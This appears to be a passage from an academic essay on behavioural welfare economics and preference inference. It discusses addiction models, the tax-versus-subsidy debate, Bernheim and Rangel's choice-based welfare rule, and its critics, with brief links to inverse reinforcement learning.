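Steinhardt and Evans show that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about her true preferences, which researchers cannot see. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could be correct every day, but if it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it is correct on only 98. A researcher who chose the more accurate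 model would conclude that she likes the work, and an assistant built on that model might find her more of it.

The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If she worked for 999 days, the wrong model would be right 99.9 percent of the time, and the model with the correct goal would be no more accurate if it wrongly predicted a single day off.

A model whose structure is closer to the truth can still predict less well if its details are wrong. One could expect a model that correctly represents a person's goal to predict her choices better, at least with a real record, which contains more detail. Someone studying for an exam, for example, chooses different books from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this expectation is reasonable, but they give an example from language modelling where a similar one failed. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure,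 yet models that treated language as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

They suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the person's goal. In their example, we learn much more about what she wants from day 100 than from another dull day. But a researcher needs some idea of her possible goals to know which days matter.

### A tax or a subsidy

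Economists' advice on addictive goods shows how much can depend on the model of mistakes. Gruber and Köszegi's model of present bias supports a higher cigarette tax than the theory of rational addiction does. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, which leave aside harm to others, the best policy is a subsidy. It is 11 percent of the price for a heroin-like drug, or 22 dollars on a week's supply, and 17 percent for a cigarette-like one, or 12 dollars.

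The present-bias model and the cue-triggered model both imply that people smoke too much. A tax can make up for the future harm that a present-biased smoker neglects, but it can't correct cue-triggered mistakes, because smokers ignore the price when a cue puts them in the hot mode and make no mistake in the cold mode.

This explains why a tax may not help, but the case for a subsidy also depends on insurance. People who try a drug do not know whether they will become addicted, and they cannot buy insurance against addiction. Those who become addicted often lose income. A subsidy gives them some money back instead of taking more, as a tax would.

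Suppose that 10 people in a village of 100 are addicted, and that each would lapse once this week, at a personal cost of 50 dollars. The government charges 5 dollars for each lapse and shares the revenue equally among all 100 people. For the present-bias figures, suppose also that the charge prevents four lapses.

| | Present bias | Cue-triggered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses prevented | 4 | 0 |
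| Harm avoided | 200 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Revenue | 30 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Net payment by each person who lapses | 4.70 dollars | 4.50 dollars |
| Gain for each person who is not addicted | 0.30 dollars | 0.50 dollars |

If the lapses are cue-triggered, the tax only moves money from addicted people to everyone else. This does harm if addicted people are poorer and so value each dollar more. A subsidy would move money the other way, although everyone would pay for it through other taxes. In the simulations, a small subsidy for the heroin-like drug made consumers better off by about 7 cents for each dollar the government raised to pay for it.

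To settle the disagreement, an economist would need to know how much a higher price reduces mistaken use, not just total sales. In the simulations, a 1 percent price rise reduces use of the heroin-like drug by nearly 1 percent, yet a subsidy is still the best policy. In this model, the price affects people's plans but not what they do in the hot mode.

Bernheim and Rangel did not intend their percentages as policy recommendations. They noted that harm to others might still justify a tax, and concluded only that harm to users themselves is a reason for a lower tax, not a higher one. The cigarette subsidy is also unstable. It jumped from 17 to 91 percent of the price when they chose the best subsidies for cigarettes and rehabilitation together, and they had not yet worked out why.

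### Protecting against a wrong model

Researchers can fit several models of mistakes and check whether their conclusions change. For example, allowing for hyperbolic discounting as well as noise prevented the wrong conclusion about Alice and her unfinished paper. If several models fit equally well, researchers can report the range of answers. For cigarettes, the range would run from a subsidy to a substantial tax, which is too wide to guide the choice of a rate.

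Some policies may still do well whichever model of the smoker is right. If shops sold cigarettes only to people who had ordered them the day before, a present-biased smoker who planned to abstain would not order any, and neither would a smoker who worried that cues would trigger her to smoke. A rational addict would be worse off only when she had an unexpected reason to smoke.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems. It examines which actions a system might take, given the observer's uncertainty about how the system represents the world, instead of settling on a single best guess.

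A range is useful only if at least one of the models behind it is close to the truth. Similarly, Skalse and Abate say that considering fewer reward functions can remove the worst cases but helps only if the true one remains. They also suggest combining IRL with other kinds of data and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function. Another option is to assume less about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do, without assuming they are nearly optimal from the start.

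Testing a model in new settings provides stronger evidence than collecting more data of the same kind. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently varied environments can carry over to new ones even if the data do not identify it completely. The most useful settings are those in which the models make different predictions. For example, learning on day 50 that her goal had become impossible would probably make the person with the dull task stop working if she cared only about the goal, but not if she enjoyed the work.

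## Which choices count as true preferences

Researchers with a full record of what a smoker does, says and feels, and of what happens in her brain when she lights a cigarette, would still have to decide which of her choices express what she wants. If she pays on Sunday to abstain and smokes on Thursday, an economist who wants to help her must favour one of these choices or find a standard that favours neither. Economists and philosophers disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that she has a true preference at all.

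### The case for the cold mode

In Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model, the hot mode is a malfunction, so what the smoker does in that mode isn't evidence of what she wants. Some theories of self-control would instead treat the hot mode as a second self with its own tastes. Every cigarette would then satisfy one self or the other, so the theory would rule out mistakes by assumption, regardless of the evidence.

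Bernheim and Rangel reject the second self because of how they think the brain works. In their account, the fast forecasting system and slower reasoning both help a person predict pleasure, but neither produces it. Their predictions can therefore be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. In the earlier one-week example, a cigarette brought the smoker 3 units of benefit and 18 units of future loss. If a cue leads her to expect 25 units of benefit, she smokes, although she would have abstained with an accurate forecast. An economist can call this a mistake without deciding how much she should care about her health, because the judgment is based on how she herself weighs the benefit against the loss.

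Experiments on rats show how strongly the dopamine system can drive behaviour. When rats could stimulate their own dopamine systems by pressing a lever, they pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times an hour, ignored food and endured electric shocks to reach it.

A critic can accept all this and still deny that brain evidence shows which process reflects the person's true preferences. A scan may show that the fast system drove a choice, but to call the choice an error, we also have to assume that the smoker wanted the pleasure that the system predicted. If she smokes to keep a friend company, a disappointing cigarette may still have been worth smoking. The fast system is also part of normal decision-making, since Bernheim and Rangel report that people in whom it is damaged struggle with quite simple choices. People make bad forecasts in the cold mode too. The heroin patients described earlier seem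 to have underestimated their future craving when they had just taken a dose.

These replies narrow the defence of cold preferences but do not defeat it. If a smoker lights up because she expects a pleasure that does not come, her false forecast is a good reason to discount that choice, but not to trust everything she decides in the cold mode. This reason also does not apply to a present-biased smoker who knows exactly how the cigarette will feel and, on Thursday, cares less about the harm.

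### A rule without hidden preferences

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) stopped looking for hidden preferences. They now held that an economist should respect choices because they are choices, whatever process produced them. Where a person's choices conflict, the economist should rely on the comparisons in which the person chooses consistently.

A choice situation has two parts. One is the set of options, $X$. The other is a condition, $d$, such as the time of day or the way someone presents the options, which may affect the choice but is not part of what the person gets. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options she is willing to choose in that situation, and let $G$ be the collection of situations that the economist takes into account. Then $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$, written $xP^*y$, if

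$$y\notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every }(X,d)\in G\text{ in which }x\text{ and }y\text{ are both available}$$

In other words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

The rule still works when someone's choices between pairs form a cycle, which no single ranking can explain. Suppose a smoker chooses abstaining over nicotine gum, gum over a cigarette, and a cigarette over abstaining, but abstains when offered all three. The rule ranks abstaining above gum and gum above smoking, but leaves abstaining and smoking unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

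Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule itself never ranks options in a circle. Also, if she would pick an option from some set in a situation that belongs to $G$, the rule ranks nothing else in that set above it. No other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options.

### The smoker before and after exclusion

At first, the rule does not rank the invented smoker's two options. She abstained in 80 weeks and smoked in 20, with both options open every time, so neither is unambiguously better. Her payments to the clinic don't change this, because they only add evidence for one option, and the ranking does not depend on how much evidence each option has.

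But the economist may remove a situation from $G$ as suspect if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we go by the choice he made when he heard the whole description. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts his choices in the situations that remain. He has misunderstood the options, but he may have chosen sensibly given what he believed about them.

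They apply the same reasoning to addiction, discounting choices that an addict makes near cues and relying on other choices, such as commitments made in advance. If all 20 of the smoker's lapses happened in the hot mode, excluding them leaves a record in which she never smokes when she could abstain, so abstaining is unambiguously better. This conclusion matches that of the 2004 model and rests on the same neuroscience, but the neuroscience is now needed only to justify excluding some choices, since the remaining choices show that abstaining is better.

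The result fails if the economist cannot exclude even one cigarette. Suppose that in 5 of the 20 weeks when she smoked, she had ordered the cigarettes a day ahead, with no cue nearby. She abstained in 80 of the 85 weeks that still count, but her choices no longer show whether she prefers abstaining to smoking.

If a smoker abstains in some weeks and smokes in 5 others, an economist may be able to resolve the conflict by describing her options in more detail. If those 5 weeks were the only ones with a family crisis, then abstaining is better for her in ordinary weeks and smoking is better in a crisis. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when the added detail concerns the experience and not the act of choosing. They suggest testing this by asking whether the detail would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour passes because a red car is still red when another person picks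 it. The detail that the smoker made the choice herself fails because it is no longer true when a planner chooses for her. Craving is hard to classify because it changes both how a cigarette feels and how she decides whether to have one.

### What stays undecided

This caution leaves many questions unanswered. The median heroin patient priced a future dose at 35 dollars just after a dose and at 60 when craving. If both prices count, the dose is worth between 35 and 60 dollars to her, and a clinic cannot use the rule to determine whether selling it to her for 50 would make her better off.

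The conflict between the present-biased smoker's Sunday and Thursday choices is also unresolved. One could argue that she judges best on Sunday, away from temptation, or that she thinks about smoking too abstractly then and appreciates its pleasure properly only when a cigarette is within reach. Bernheim and Rangel take no side, because her choices can't show which view is right.

Asking her which choice should count does not help, because she would have to answer before Thursday's temptation, and her answer would be another judgement from a distance. We would need a reason to give that answer special authority, and if we asked her for the reason, the same question would arise about her reply. Following her usual choice is also a problem, because which choice is usual depends on how we divide up situations, and she may see her options most clearly in a rare one.

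Excluding a situation from $G$ can add verdicts of this kind but never removes any. An economist who is eager for an answer therefore has a motive to treat more of the smoker's choices as suspect.

### The case for explicit models of error

Other economists think a better remedy is to model how people go wrong. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti contrast "model-less" with "model-based" approaches and argue for the second, while acknowledging that it has its own problems. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant also use models to recover a person's preferences from imperfect choices that follow a structured procedure.

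A model can estimate preferences even when no sound choice reveals them. Suppose every shop a smoker visits keeps nicotine gum in a drawer, and she never notices it. The unambiguous-choice rule, read literally, ranks cigarettes above gum. If the economist excludes her purchases because she overlooked an option, the rule has no choices left with which to rank the two. A model of attention could use her choices among the products she does notice to estimate whether she would have bought the gum had she noticed it.

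The difficulty is choosing the model. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) analyse the same circular pattern of choices as the smoker with the gum, using letters for the options. Three well-known models each fit all four of her choices.

| Model | How she chooses | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Overlooks abstaining when the only alternative is a cigarette, and overlooks cigarettes when all three options are available | Abstain, gum, smoke |
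| Overwhelming choice | Notices only abstaining when all three options are available, and overlooks gum when the only alternative is abstaining | Gum, smoke, abstain |
| Shortlisting | Rules out cigarettes whenever gum is available, then picks the best of what is left | Smoke, abstain, gum |

Each model puts a different option first. Even if we knew which model was right, several versions of it would fit these choices: 11 of limited attention, 6 of overwhelming choice and 12 of shortlisting. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce the number by keeping only the versions closest to ordinary rational choice. In data from experiments with four and five options, this often eliminated thousands or even hundreds of thousands of versions that fitted one person's choices perfectly. More than one version generally remained, and favouring near-rational versions is itself an assumption.

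In 2016, Bernheim accepted that explicit models are compelling in some settings, but objected that economists who use them usually have to take firm positions on mental processes they barely understand. He also warned of circular reasoning, in which economists identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Economists can avoid this with independent evidence about the mistake, such as a gambler's bets for money that reveal the false belief behind her bets for fruit. Without such evidence, the model's extra precision comes from the economist's own assumptions.

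### Explaining choices without looking behind them

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer consider the search for true preferences a distraction. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that economic models do not describe the brain, so findings about the brain cannot refute them. They treat a utility function as a compact description of what someone chooses. On their view, when economists call a change an improvement for someone, they mean that she would choose it, and they leave to others the question of what would truly make her happy.

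This position is attractive because it keeps economists from presenting their own values as a discovery about other people's minds. It can also handle more cases than one might expect. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, extended so that temptation varies at random, describes a smoker who pays for commitment and sometimes smokes, without calling either choice a mistake. The London pedestrian also poses little difficulty, because visitors would presumably choose to have "Look right!" painted on the road, and that choice is enough to justify painting it.

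The smoker is a harder case because her answer depends on when we ask. She might vote for a cigarette ban on Sunday and against it on Thursday, outside the bar. If we define welfare as what she would choose, we still need to know which of these choices we mean.

Bernheim and Rangel's 2008 rule accommodates much of Gul and Pesendorfer's position, since it uses brain scans and surveys only to decide which choices to follow, never to replace a choice. Whether even this goes too far depends on why choices deserve respect. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, mentions three possible reasons: choices are good evidence of well-being, a government that defers to them tends to govern better, or choice matters in itself. Someone who respects choices as evidence of well-being has good reason to make an exception for a choice based on a misreading. Someone who values choice in itself may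 not, although it is odd to insist on following a blind man's response to a page he could not read.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people have true preferences to recover. They use "preference purification" for the attempt to reconstruct what someone would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. In their view, this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what the person wants, and the shell causes the errors. They argue that economists study the shell in detail but take the agent's rationality for granted.

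Their best evidence comes from experiments in which people are inconsistent but neither answer is plainly wrong. In one, students given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of 7.12 dollars, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at 3.12. Being given the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this does not show whether 7.12 is too high or 3.12 too low. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Their hunger when choosing was irrelevant to what they would want at a fixed time next week, but this does not show that the healthier snack was the right choice.

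Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on her judgement. There is no such independent ranking of a cigarette against a week of abstinence for a smoker. But if researchers can show that a cue made her expect too much pleasure, they have a reason to distrust one particular answer, which they lack in the case of the mug.

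Consistent behaviour would not prove that an inner agent exists either. Bernheim cites work by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti on people who choose by going through a checklist. A person might pick a cafe by keeping those within five minutes' walk, then those with outdoor tables, and so on until one is left. They behave exactly as if they were maximising a utility function, though they may never have compared the cafes overall.

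In his 2016 essay, Bernheim gives up the idea of an inner agent. He calls true preferences fictions that may be useful in describing behaviour. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these feelings against each other only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. So there may be no single right price for a mug. If the price someone would accept for one varies from 3 to 5 dollars depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that the mug is worth at least 3 and at most 5 dollars to her.

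Judging outcomes is different from judging how to reach them. In Bernheim's example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red box of apples because she thinks the yellow one contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her choice of box deserves no deference because she was misinformed. Her preference for apples over pears still deserves deference, and an economist who thinks she ought to like pears has no objective basis for overruling it.

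This reply meets the charge that Bernheim needs a rational agent inside the person, but much then depends on what a cue does. If the bar makes the smoker overestimate how good a cigarette will be, she is like Norma with the wrong box. If it only makes the pleasure more vivid, so that she gives it more weight, she has made a judgement in a particular context, which should be respected under Bernheim's principles. Bernheim and Rangel's 2008 list of processing failures also includes attending to too few of the options. A smoker outside the bar who thinks only of the cigarette may have overlooked the alternative, or may be giving it little weight. It is hard to see what observation would show which is true.

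Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. An obvious test of this proposal is a smoker who pays to have fewer options. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations of his alternative. *The Econ within or the Econ above* instead defends purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, a purified preference needs no inner agent, though the paper acknowledges that two pressing challenges remain.

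### The danger of overruling people

Bernheim and Rangel themselves raise a political objection. Revealed preference protects people from anyone who claims to know their true interests. If we say drug use can be a mistake, someone may say the same about a person's religion, reading or sexual orientation. Their main example is homosexuality, which psychiatrists once classed as a disorder. The psychiatrists based that judgement mainly on departures from a supposed norm, not on evidence that anyone's decision process had failed.

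They therefore set a high scientific threshold, which requires objective evidence that choices and preferences systematically diverge in that setting. They place cases on a range from choices that reflect preferences to choices that don't. Musical taste is at the first end, since a fan of the rock band Hoobastank gains nothing from an official opinion that Vivaldi is better. Sexual orientation is near that end, and eating disorders and psychoses are near the other. They place addiction with the disorders because of the evidence about forecasts. Danger alone doesn't meet the threshold, since hang-gliding is also dangerous and people are free to choose it.

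The history of homosexuality also shows that some of the evidence that the smoker truly prefers not to smoke can mislead. A gay man in the 1950s might have resolved to stop seeing men, paid for treatment, stayed away from certain bars and regretted each "lapse". His intentions, relapses and commitments would look just like the smoker's. A rule that always treated cold-mode choices as true preferences would count his relationships as mistakes, even though his resolutions may only reflect fear of prison and disgrace. The smoker's case is different because there is independent evidence that a drug distorts her forecasts. Such evidence has to concern the error itself. A difference between two groups' brains would not be enough, because people who want different things can be expected to have different brains.

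The 2008 rule adds some protection by requiring an economist to state which choices she has excluded, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back and see whether the conclusion changes. She must also base her verdict on other choices by the same person. Bernheim and Rangel would make an exception for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as young children and people with advanced dementia, and allow substitutes based on similar people with sound judgement. The boundary of this exception is partly a convention, and they admit that it is hard to say objectively why an irresponsible 19-year-old's choices are legitimate and a 14-year-old's are not.

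A government can also limit the harm from misclassifying a choice by intervening mildly. Bernheim and Rangel stress that it is very difficult to tell whether a particular act of drug use is deliberate or compulsive, which strengthens the case for the milder measures they recommend. If the smoker did want her cigarette, a disturbing picture on the packet causes her only a moment's discomfort, while a criminal ban could leave her with a conviction.
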